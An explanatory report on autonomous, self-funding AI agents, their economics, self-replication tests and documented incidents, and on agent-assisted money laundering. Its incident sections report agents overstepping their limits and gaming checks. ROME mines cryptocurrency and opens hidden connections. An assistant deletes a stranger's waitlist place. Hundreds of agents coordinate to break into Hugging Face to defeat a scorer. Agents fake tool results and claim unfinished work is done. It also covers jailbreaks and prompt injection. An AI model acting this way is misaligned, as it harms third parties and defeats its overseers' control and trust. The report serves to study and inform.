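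People made the important decisions about Truth Terminal's actions. Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed GOAT, then approved the post himself. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he describes choosing among alternative continuations of its text. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, points out that a person created the coin and that Truth Terminal could act only through Ayrey, so strangers who tried to trick it into sending them money could not succeed. Lazar's and Ayrey's accounts both contradict Hu and Rong (2025), who write in *Spore in the Wild* that Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself.

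Truth Terminal took in far more than it cost to run, but it belongs at level 1 because it could not post or spend without a person. Its income is also hard to repeat. Traders gave it tokens because it was famous, and thousands of similar bots could not all attract that much attention. Most of the wealth was also lost while still on paper, as GOAT's total value passed $1 billion and later settled at around $80 million.

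### Spore.fun

In December 2024, Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched Spore.fun, a contest in which AI agents were meant to raise money to keep themselves running without a human operator. Each agent issued its own memecoin, promoted it on X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose coin reached a total value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin didn't reach that value in time, for example within 14 days, the agent was supposed to delete itself.

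Hu and Rong followed the project for four months and interviewed two of its developers. The cycle worked as designed at first, producing 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 all 13 were dead, but the original agent survived, with $114,072 in its wallet.

Trading bots did much of the damage by buying up the first supply of new coins within moments, which drove ordinary buyers away and wiped out an early generation of agents. The developers wrote a hasty defence that annoyed legitimate buyers, and then a better one. Online trolls also repeated an insult so often that it filled an agent's memory and the agent began repeating it.

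Spore.fun comes closer to level 2 than Truth Terminal does, because its agents paid for computing from their own funds. But their revenue came from people betting on their coins, and it dried up when interest in memecoins fell. The agents also relied on people to write their defences against the trading bots. Those people kept a switch that could terminate any agent, and X could suspend an agent's account at any time. Hu and Rong conclude that the agents' independence was provisional. The developers had to rescue the experiment twice in a few months, so it is weak evidence that agents can look after themselves.

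### Automaton

In February 2026, Sigil Wen of Conway Research released Automaton, an open-source agent designed to stop when it can no longer pay for itself. It checks its balance as it works and cuts its spending when funds run low. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, Wen called it "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human".

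*Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (Nancy, 2026) reports that more than 18,000 agents registered within days. Traders created a coin named after the project and briefly pushed the coin's total value above $11 million. Neither figure measures what the agents earned.

Wen's own account suggests that he was paying for many of the agents' computing. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), which summarises an interview, reports that he bought server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he reached the limit on his personal credit cards. Each $1,000 purchase came to less than six cents per agent across 18,000 agents. The rapid use of free credits shows that the agents were running, but an agent that covered its own costs would not have needed them.

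Wen was vague about which ways of earning money worked, and said successful agents keep quiet for the same reason traders do. That is a fair reason to hide a strategy, but it does not prevent anyone from publishing total income and spending for a sample of agents, which would show whether any of them broke even. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* was sympathetic to the experiment but described the project's ability to deliver at any meaningful scale as "yet to be verified".

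Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Wen, "Bro, this is wrong." He mainly objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI, giving people fewer chances to notice and correct mistakes. He argued that this longer loop produces junk that solves nobody's problems for now, and raises the risk of irreversible harm once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. He also questioned how sovereign these agents are when most depend on models run by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

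Nader Dabit, a former head of developer relations at the crypto company Eigen Labs, answered that the industry needs more strange experiments and that bad ideas can be left to fail. This is reasonable when a failed experiment harms only its backers, and Automaton's early failures probably cost little more than Wen's server credits. Buterin worries about later versions, which might cheat customers for weeks before anyone looked. The simulated businesses support that worry, because several leading models lied to suppliers or fixed prices when profit was the goal. An agent that shuts down when its balance reaches zero is under at least as much pressure to earn.

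### Registered agents and paid agents

Many agents besides Automaton's register on public blockchains, shared ledgers that anyone can read. The ERC-8004 standard gives each agent an identity and lets others post ratings of it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three networks up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service, about 12,000 agents in total, or 7%.

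The share of working businesses may be even lower than 7%, since an agent can list a service that no one has paid for. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents, and more than half of the agents had no description file.

The ratings do not help much either. Some record an agent's revenue, averaging about $1,640, but anyone can enter any number. The median cost of posting a rating on Base was about a quarter of a cent, and Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake reviewing among 90.6% of reviewers there.

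Payments are better evidence. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted payments on Base that used x402, a standard that lets programs pay each other small amounts automatically. Over 30 days in July and August 2026, 16,892 buyers made 11.64 million payments to 84,314 sellers. The payments averaged five and a half cents and totaled $639,049, or about $7.60 per seller.

The average seller could have paid for about two days of a server that costs $4 a day, or $120 a month. If the model cost a dollar an hour, the full $639,049 would keep fewer than 900 agents running non-stop for a month, even with no other costs. By then, 386,665 identities had been registered across all networks.

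A few sellers may earn far more than the average. Some agents also earn money in ways this count leaves out, such as trading, ordinary card payments or other networks. But Jin and colleagues do not establish that the sellers are autonomous agents, and many could be companies that sell data to other people's software. The study has no figures for sellers' costs, so it cannot show that any agent broke even. It does put an upper limit on how many could have covered their costs from sales on this market alone.

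### Which stages of copying succeed

Level 3 requires an agent to copy itself. *RepliBench*, from the UK's AISI, tests the abilities this would take and divides them into four stages: obtaining the model's own files, obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy to run on a new machine, and keeping it running there. All the tests ran in closed environments, and many outside services were simulated.

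In the first results, models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies and keep them running. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check. AISI saw this as a significant barrier to using ordinary financial services without human help, but expected later models to do better.

Scores then rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models on 11 of the 20 groups of tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models were still best at simplified versions of the early stages and weakest at running and maintaining copies.

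An agent can average 60% across the stages and still have a very low chance of completing all of them. If it succeeded 90% of the time at two stages and 30% at the other two, it would complete all four only about 7% of the time. AISI considered success in real conditions unlikely at that point, and warned that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself outside the tests. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than those AISI tested, so these results probably understate what is now possible. The stages test only whether a model can make a copy, so passing them all would not show that the copy could earn enough to pay for itself.

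### How many could survive

Wen expects agents to eventually outnumber people as computing gets cheaper, although he expects most individual agents to fail. Qu and colleagues argue that developers have reasons to build self-sovereign agents, since an agent that can move is less exposed to any one platform's rules. They also argue that some people will release such agents as experiments regardless of the law. They think controls by cloud companies and governments would make these agents rarer but not eliminate them, and that even a few could do serious damage, as some early computer viruses did.

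Others expect a longer wait. Denis Romanovskiy, chief information officer of the software company Softswiss, said in February 2026 that agents' memory, planning and use of tools were not yet dependable enough for unsupervised work, and that computing was still expensive. Models have improved a lot since then, which weakens his objections more than it weakens the argument from competition, because every rival can also use the cheaper and more reliable models.

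Shutting agents down can shrink their population even if it takes days. Qu and colleagues say that a family of agents persists if it creates copies faster than others remove them. For example, if each new copy needs a starting budget of $140, an agent that gains $14 a day can afford one every ten days. If hosting companies close each agent after eight days on average, the population halves about every four weeks, even though every agent is profitable while it runs. Copies that compete for the same clients would also push down the price of their work, so they would take longer to save for the next copy. Proposals to make agents identify themselves could speed up removal.

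Qu and colleagues are probably right that somebody will eventually run an agent that earns enough to cover its own costs, and a small one may already exist undocumented. Large numbers of such agents are much less likely in ordinary markets, because having no owner is a handicap in nearly all lawful work. A self-funding agent would have to compete with companies that use the same models at the same cost and also have people who can pass an identity check, sign a contract and cover losses in a bad month.

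Having an agent pay for itself is an advantage when nobody wants to be held responsible for it. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built for a harmless purpose could drift into spam or phishing if those paid better than honest work, and that its owner might by then have lost interest or control. They expect good safety training to make this less likely, but not to rule it out.

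## Incident reports: what agents did outside their instructions

An agent can cause trouble even when its owner is still interested in it and in control of it. In 2025 and 2026, without being asked, agents mined cryptocurrency on their developers' machines, gave away a fortune in tokens, ran up a large server bill, caused a stranger to lose a place on a gym waitlist and broke into another company.

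### Mining cryptocurrency during training

ROME is a coding agent that a team affiliated with Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Its tasks were mostly programming jobs in isolated environments. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that the agent also probed the company's internal network, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training. None of this was in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks.

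The researchers first learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. They suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, they found that the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

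The mining took computing power away from training and made training more expensive. The paper's account of the episode leaves out how many runs were affected, how much the agent mined and who would have received the coins. The team and Alibaba did not respond to questions from Axios. According to the Axios article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the researchers tightened the model's restrictions. They also added training tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of safe ways to complete them.

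Mining coins doesn't help an agent pass a programming test, and the paper does not show that mining ever raised the agent's score. That gives little support to the paper's description of the mining as an "instrumental" side effect of training, which suggests that it served some other goal. The agent may have been repeating something from its training data. The episode is good evidence that an agent can misuse its computing power, though there is little evidence in it that the agent wanted money.

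### A wallet with 52 million forgotten tokens

In February 2026, Nik Pash gave an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde an account on X, access to trading tools and a wallet containing $50,000. Its only goal was to be itself and have fun. Pash (writing as pashpashpash) explains in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that strangers then launched a token in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

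One morning the agent's session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. Pash had to start a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent resumed tipping beggars but did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens.

Soon afterwards, someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly that amount of the token and checked its balance only after the purchase. It mistook its entire balance of 52 million tokens for the amount it had just bought and sent all of it. Pash found out when people on X began tagging him.

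OpenClaw has a safeguard against this kind of forgetting. Before it summarizes a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save important facts to a file. The crash ended the session before any summary, so this step never ran.

The loss was smaller than the headlines suggested. Pash's figure of about $450,000 and the $441,000 in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) are the number of tokens multiplied by their market price. There were too few buyers for that many tokens at that price, and BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) puts the proceeds at about $40,000. The story also drew traders to the token, and their fees went to the agent's wallet, which held more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

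The mistake was so profitable that some people wondered whether it was a publicity stunt. Noelle (2026), in *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For*, argues that this makes no difference because the weakness is real either way. The article promotes a product that controls agents' spending, but this point is fair.

BlockEden.xyz says instead that the agent misplaced a decimal point and sent 52.4 million tokens rather than 52,439. Pash's version is more convincing, because a thousandfold error would be unlikely to match the wallet's entire contents. A code-enforced limit of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped the payment in either case.

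### A $6,531 bill for a network scan

DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet. On 9 May 2026, an agent asked DN42's administrators for help joining so it could make "an index of the network". It said its instructions did not let it write code in repositories and it had only a week before its access to Amazon's cloud services expired. The members told it to read the registration guide.

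The agent later submitted its own registration request and set up servers at Amazon for the scan. Lan Tian (2026) reports in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that the owner shut the agent down after 24 hours and got a bill for $6,531.30.

The owner didn't say how complete the index should be. One block that Lan Tian discusses, fd00::/8, contains $2^{120}$ addresses. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 billion billion years, so no number of rented servers could have finished the job. Without a set budget, an agent can always justify renting another server for a task like this.

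It is hard to say how much of the bill was the agent's fault. Lan Tian's account includes sections on "gaslighting" the agent and wasting its Amazon traffic, so members of the network seem to have tried to increase its costs. One member suspected that the first message was a scam written by a person. The owner's side is missing, and the only evidence of bankruptcy is the word in the title.

### A stranger's place on a waitlist

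In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man called Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book a popular morning class at his gym. The assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, found a flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes the report.

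Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a class that week, and asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the software did not check who owned a reservation. The assistant removed the first person in the queue, described this as a test and told Andrew, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already". AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber security organisation, reports that the assistant later said it could not restore the stranger's place.

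The harm was minor, but Andrew learned of it only because the assistant told him. If it had reported just his new position, he might have assumed someone had dropped out.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* says he asked the assistant to move him up the queue, but Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* says he asked only whether that was possible. If he was asking a question, the assistant should have answered it without changing the queue. Even if he was giving an instruction, most people would have understood that he did not want to take somebody else's place.

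ASD (2026), Australia's signals and cyber security agency, called the case an example of specification gaming, where an agent meets the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. ASD advises people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to review their actions, particularly those that may affect other people. The advice to review actions is more useful here, because hardly anyone would have considered a gym booking risky.

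### Seven hundred agents against Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, break into a program through one specified weakness, and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove it had done so. About 1,200 agents instead found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

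These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. One of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents formed large teams even though they had been completely separate.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its exercises are faulty because the program cannot be broken into using the specified weakness. An agent given one of these exercises can succeed only by cheating. Most of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had impossible exercises. On 8 July, one of them started a message board on an internal system that the agents shared. Over the next five days, agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

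*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents took less than four hours to work out how to produce the flag for any exercise. They didn't just submit the flags, because they believed the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI had not included this check, so the flags would have passed.

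The agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. As part of this effort, they attacked Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details left exposed online. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own code on the company's servers.

The agents also organised themselves. One sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When an experiment was likely to ruin the results of the agent that ran it, some agents recruited others that had little of their budget left. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy".

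The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. They expected the research to help all of them and were generally inclined to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some settings, which may be why they treated messages from strangers as instructions.

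A few agents refused to go along with at least some of the activity. Readers' comments on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* highlight one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another agent vetoed a plan to manipulate people, although it had found the login details.

No agent is known to have asked a person whether any of this was allowed, a point the journalist Ezra Klein and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner discussed in an interview. In *Fragments*, the software engineer Fowler (2026) adds that none of the agents reported the others either. An agent in an automated test may have no obvious way to reach a person, so developers who want agents to ask would have to give them a way to reach one and reward them for using it.

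While dealing with a server outage, people at OpenAI wiped an earlier message board without knowing it existed, and the agents found another way to communicate within two days, according to Axios. Hugging Face spotted the intrusion, according to SBS News' *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?* OpenAI later changed how it contains its agents.

### How far to trust the investigation

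OpenAI chose the dates METR could cover, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood looked only at 7 to 13 July, while OpenAI published its own report. The agents had been using message boards in training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR was not asked to assess the earlier message-board use, the later break-ins, or how much damage the attack did to Hugging Face.

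About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal OpenAI model that METR could not test. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the other 5%. It also did most of the reading for METR's review, because many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive.

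Agents also faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. But a supervisor who relied on those transcripts could be fooled too.

One commenter on the forum would not call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could remove material and decide whether to invite METR back. Another objected mainly to its narrow scope. METR took no payment, though it used free computing from OpenAI worth about $400,000, and it says that no important information was removed without a note in the text. The reported number of agents involved is probably close to right, because METR estimates that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The explanation of their motives is less certain, because it relies more on GPT-5.6 Sol to choose and interpret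 examples.

### More incidents once companies looked

The break-in prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Fowler reports that it found three incidents in which its models had accessed other organisations' data without authorisation. RMIT's *Anthropic’s Claude hacks outside companies* adds that OpenAI disclosed attacks on four organisations at about the same time.

More cases followed in September. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI agents that were given a web research test and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis. Australia's prime minister then announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a public health website (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face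 incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the worst.

Anthropic found its three incidents because it went looking, and it might have found some of them earlier if it had looked earlier. So this run of disclosures does not show that agents suddenly got worse in the summer of 2026.

### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

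Researchers can also try to provoke failures. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents with email, chat, files and lasting memory for their paper *Agents of Chaos*. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any command on their own machines and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

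The study describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, revealed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe habits to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a job when it had not.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret password, then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After more pressure, it offered to reset its email program entirely. It asked the researcher to confirm, although the researcher had no right to approve the action, and then went ahead. The agent lost access to its own mail, and it had not properly checked that the secret was gone.

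When left to themselves, the agents took less initiative than ROME or the Hugging Face attackers. They rarely scheduled their own work and usually waited for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. One agent, told to check email and reply when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when a message was dealt with. The models in the summer incidents were newer and more capable, and many were trying to achieve a score, which may explain some of the difference.

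Shapira and colleagues deliberately ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent, so their results describe installations that ignore this advice better than those that follow it.

### Five causes

The cases can be sorted by what set the agent on the wrong course, though most had more than one cause.

| Main cause | Case | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|
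| Lost state | The wallet | No limit on the size of a transfer |
| Underspecified goal | The server bill | No spending limit, and members who tried to waste the agent's money |
| Underspecified goal | The gym waitlist | Software that did not check who owned a reservation |
| Excessive permissions | ROME's mining | Training that may have rewarded exploring with tools |
| Pursuit of a score | Hugging Face | Impossible exercises and a shared system |
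| Manipulation by others | The email reset in *Agents of Chaos* | Unrestricted access to the agent's machine |

ROME is the hardest case to classify because its permissions allowed it to mine cryptocurrency but don't explain why it started. The Hugging Face agents resemble the agents that fixed prices in simulated vending businesses, since both broke rules they had recognised in order to improve a measured result.

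Each cause has its own remedy. Better memory would have prevented the wasted tokens but not the loss of the stranger's place on the waitlist, and a clearer goal would not have protected the agent that obeyed the wrong person. Tighter permissions would have helped in more of these cases than any other change, because they limit the damage whatever the agent is trying to do. But they have to hold up against an agent that looks for ways around them, as the Hugging Face attackers did when they got into the company's servers without ever being given access.

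### Why incidents give no rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that an agent can do something. To estimate how often agents do it, researchers also need to know how many runs there were and what share of incidents became public. If agents complete $N$ runs, something goes wrong in a share $p$ of them, people notice a share $d$ of those incidents and publish a share $r$ of what they notice, then the expected number of published incidents is

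$$N \times p \times d \times r.$$

Suppose five incidents become public out of a million runs. If people noticed and published every incident, the rate is 1 in 200,000. If they noticed one in ten and published one in ten of those, there were 500 incidents and the rate is 1 in 2,000. The five reports alone can't establish which rate is correct. Some incidents are also more likely to become public than others. The gym incident might never have become public if the assistant hadn't mentioned it, while a lobster-themed agent that gave away a fortune was certain to make the news.

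The Hugging Face break-in is closer to one event with 700 participants than to 700 independent pieces of evidence, because most of the attackers ran on the same model and read the same messages. The share of agents that used the board is also uncertain, since METR gives the total number of agents only as tens of thousands. The share would be 6% if the total was 20,000 and 1.3% if it was 90,000.

*Agents of Chaos* has a similar limit. Its researchers kept testing the agents until something broke, and they state that they did not set out to estimate failure rates. The count of eleven cases in two weeks reflects the persistence of twenty experts as much as the agents' behavior.

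A company could better estimate the incident rate by examining randomly chosen runs, whether or not anything seemed wrong. If it found no incidents in 1,000 runs, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%. A company that runs a million agents a day could get this result and still have nearly 3,000 incidents a day. The estimate would apply only to the kind of work sampled, and only if the reviewers could recognise an incident. It would also be of little use for judging the risk of very rare disasters.

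## Money laundering by agents: threat analyses, law and payment controls

No court case or official report has publicly identified an AI agent that laundered money, whether for a criminal or on its own initiative. Official warnings are mostly about what agents could do. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets global standards against money laundering. Its 2025 survey of emerging risks, *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, lists laundering by agents with little human oversight as a potential risk. FATF also briefly describes four scenarios, several drawn from real cases, but does not identify which ones or explain how much the software decided for itself.

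FATF (2026) describes AI as an emerging risk factor in fraud, hacking and money laundering, but its example is recruitment scams in which people used fake profiles and deepfake video interviews to steal more than $1 million in cryptocurrency. The European Banking Authority (EBA) found in 2025 that criminals use AI to automate laundering, according to The Payments Association's *EBA opinion on money laundering and terrorist financing risks*. This automation could be anything from a simple program to an agent. The EU's new anti-laundering authority, AMLA, also counts AI among its main worries, according to Central Banking's *AI, geopolitics, crypto among top AML worries* (2026).

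The most closely related prosecutions involve people who used AI for advice or disguise. A former FBI supervisor pleaded guilty to fraud and money laundering after stealing $2.47 million in cryptocurrency, according to Lenta.ru's *Агент ФБР украл почти три миллиона долларов и посоветовался с ИИ* (2026). The AI answered questions about leaving the country, according to TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto*. Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* covers three men accused of using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers.

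The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that agents don't launder money. A blockchain records a transfer the same way whether a person or a program made it, so investigators may have come across an agent without knowing it.

### Three ways an agent could become involved

Textbooks divide money laundering into three stages:

- Placement: criminal money enters the financial system.
- Layering: further transactions separate the money from its source.
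- Integration: the money returns to its owner as apparently lawful wealth.

A criminal could direct an agent to do any of this. *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime*, by the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, describes layering as especially easy to automate because it takes the most work. But TRM Labs acknowledges that ordinary programs already speed it up. Thieves took $2.87 billion in nearly 150 cryptocurrency hacks in 2025, about half of it in one theft from the exchange Bybit. The US Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026) attributes that theft to North Korea. Criminals with those skills can manage without agents. Agents may help unskilled offenders more. Europol told the FATF survey that such offenders can already use off-the-shelf AI for crimes that once took expertise.

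An agent with a lawful goal could also end up laundering money. Suppose a stranger offers the tea shop's agent a 5% commission, or €400, to receive €8,000 and pass it on. If the shop makes €2 on each tin and sells six a day, it would need more than a month to earn that from tea. An agent told only to make money has no stated reason to refuse. Agents in simulated businesses fixed prices and lied to suppliers for profit, though that doesn't show they would accept this offer. TRM Labs also describes a more innocent case, in which an agent looking for the best return sends money through a sanctioned business because nobody told it not to.

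Finally, an outsider could trick an agent into moving someone else's money, for example with a prompt injection hidden in an invoice. The owner may then be the victim of a theft, or may find that the shop's account has handled stolen money.

### The argument about cryptocurrency

Much of the concern is about agents that hold cryptocurrency, because banks have less control over it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) argues from four premises.

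1. Agents can do harm by mistake, because a criminal misuses them, or because they pursue a goal in a way nobody wanted. Money is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all try to acquire it.
2. Agents can get access to cryptocurrency. Developers already offer toolkits that give them wallets, and a capable agent might write its own tools.
3. Banks can monitor, stop and often reverse payments. On a blockchain, no single company or government can block a transaction, nobody can normally undo one, and addresses carry no names. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, can also pay out automatically, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.
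4. A harmful agent with cryptocurrency would therefore be harder to stop and harder to identify than one with a bank account. It could also recruit helpers more easily, since a smart contract guarantees their payment.

Marino and Juels conclude that access to cryptocurrency creates new kinds of danger, and that many safeguards must be in place before an agent gets it. They imagine an agent that is told to increase its holdings and responds by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Its developer could shut the agent down, but the contract might keep taking victims' money.

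The third premise is too broad. Companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, can often freeze them, as Marino and Juels acknowledge. x402, the standard that many agents use for small payments, relies on stablecoins. So the argument is stronger for bitcoin than for the money agents commonly use to pay each other. Marino and Juels also show only that these harms are possible, and don't estimate how often they would happen.

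The pyramid scheme is the most convincing part because it would keep working even if the agent were discovered or shut down. A developer can add an emergency stop to a smart contract only before publishing it.

### Traces, identity checks and speed

Marino and Juels also discuss replies to their argument, including that most blockchains are public, so investigators can follow every transfer, even years later. Investigators who connect one address to a person may be able to identify who is behind a whole chain of payments. However, some services obscure the trail, and a trail that ends at an agent's wallet doesn't reveal who ran the agent.

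Another reply is that criminals usually have to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and exchanges check customers' identities. Every model failed an identity check in AISI's first tests of self-copying, but a criminal can pass the check for the agent or use a false identity. FATF describes one country where criminals opened bank accounts by combining details from stolen documents with their own, and used deepfakes to get past facial recognition.

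Exchanges also vary in how carefully they check. In FATF's 2026 survey, 83% of responding jurisdictions had passed a law requiring cryptocurrency firms to send identifying details with transfers, but almost half of those had not yet taken any action to enforce it. Transfers between wallets that people hold themselves involve no regulated firm. Of 66 jurisdictions that rated these transfers, 58 called them high risk.

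Speed helps both sides. TRM Labs argues that investigators can automate tracing and alerts just as criminals can automate transfers, which is also a reason to buy the company's software. What matters for recovering the money is the ratio between the two speeds. Suppose stolen money stays where a company can freeze it for $m$ minutes on average, and is equally likely to move on in any minute. If a freeze takes $r$ minutes, the share still within reach is

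$$e^{-r/m}.$$

If stolen money stays in place for an average of 30 minutes and investigators take two hours to respond, they can freeze about 2% of it. If they respond in ten minutes, they can freeze 72%. But if the thieves also become ten times faster, so that the money stays for only three minutes, the share falls to less than 4%. Investigators can still trace the money later, because the public record remains, but they have to freeze it before it moves. Automation is therefore more likely to help investigators find out what happened than to help victims get their money back.

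### Whether models refuse

The model itself could refuse to take part. AgentHarm, a 2024 test that AISI and Gray Swan helped develop, gave agents 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, with simulated tools. It measured how often the agents refused and, when they didn't refuse, how much of the task they completed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85% of the tasks, GPT-4o about half and Mistral Large 2 about 1%. When the testers added a jailbreak, text written to defeat a model's safeguards, Claude's refusal rate fell to about 17%.

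These rates cover every kind of harm, so they don't show how often the models would refuse to launder money. The models are also two years old. The differences between them still matter because a criminal can choose the most compliant one. FATF notes that criminals can run downloadable models on their own machines and so avoid the safeguards of commercial platforms.

In a later competition, run by Gray Swan in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 agents into breaking their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, including some that led to forbidden financial actions. If each attempt independently had the same success rate, about 3.3%, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 20 attempts.

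An agent also has to recognise the crime to refuse it. An agent that sees only an invoice and a payment request may have no way to know that the money is stolen. Better training can't supply that information, though a bank or payment company that sees the other accounts involved might have it.

### What each party answers for

Laundering offences usually require proof that someone knew the money came from crime or intended to disguise its source. TRM Labs points out that software has no legal personality and cannot form criminal intent, so investigators have to trace the agent's authority back to people. They ask who controlled the wallet, who configured the agent and who profited, and whether the person who deployed it acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently.

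A user who tells an agent to launder money is in much the same legal position as someone who uses any other program to do it. Liability is harder to judge for an owner whose agent accepts a laundering job from a stranger. If the owner knew nothing about it, a charge that requires knowledge will probably fail. The owner could become liable by learning of the payments and letting them continue, or by deliberately avoiding the truth (wilful blindness).

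This gives owners a reason not to look at their agents' records, because an owner who never looks knows less. Courts can partly correct this by considering what safeguards the owner set up. TRM Labs expects investigators to look for spending caps, monitoring and logs, and to treat their absence as possible evidence of negligence or wilful blindness. US sanctions law is stricter than laundering law, since it allows civil penalties without proof that the person knew. An owner whose agent pays a sanctioned supplier could therefore be fined for an honest mistake.

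A developer who knowingly builds an agent for laundering money may share the launderers' liability. The position is less clear for the maker of a general-purpose agent. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) explains that the global standards apply to people who control a financial service or have enough influence over it, not to the software itself. US sanctions rules do cover software developers. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, lists who pays when agents fail as an open question.

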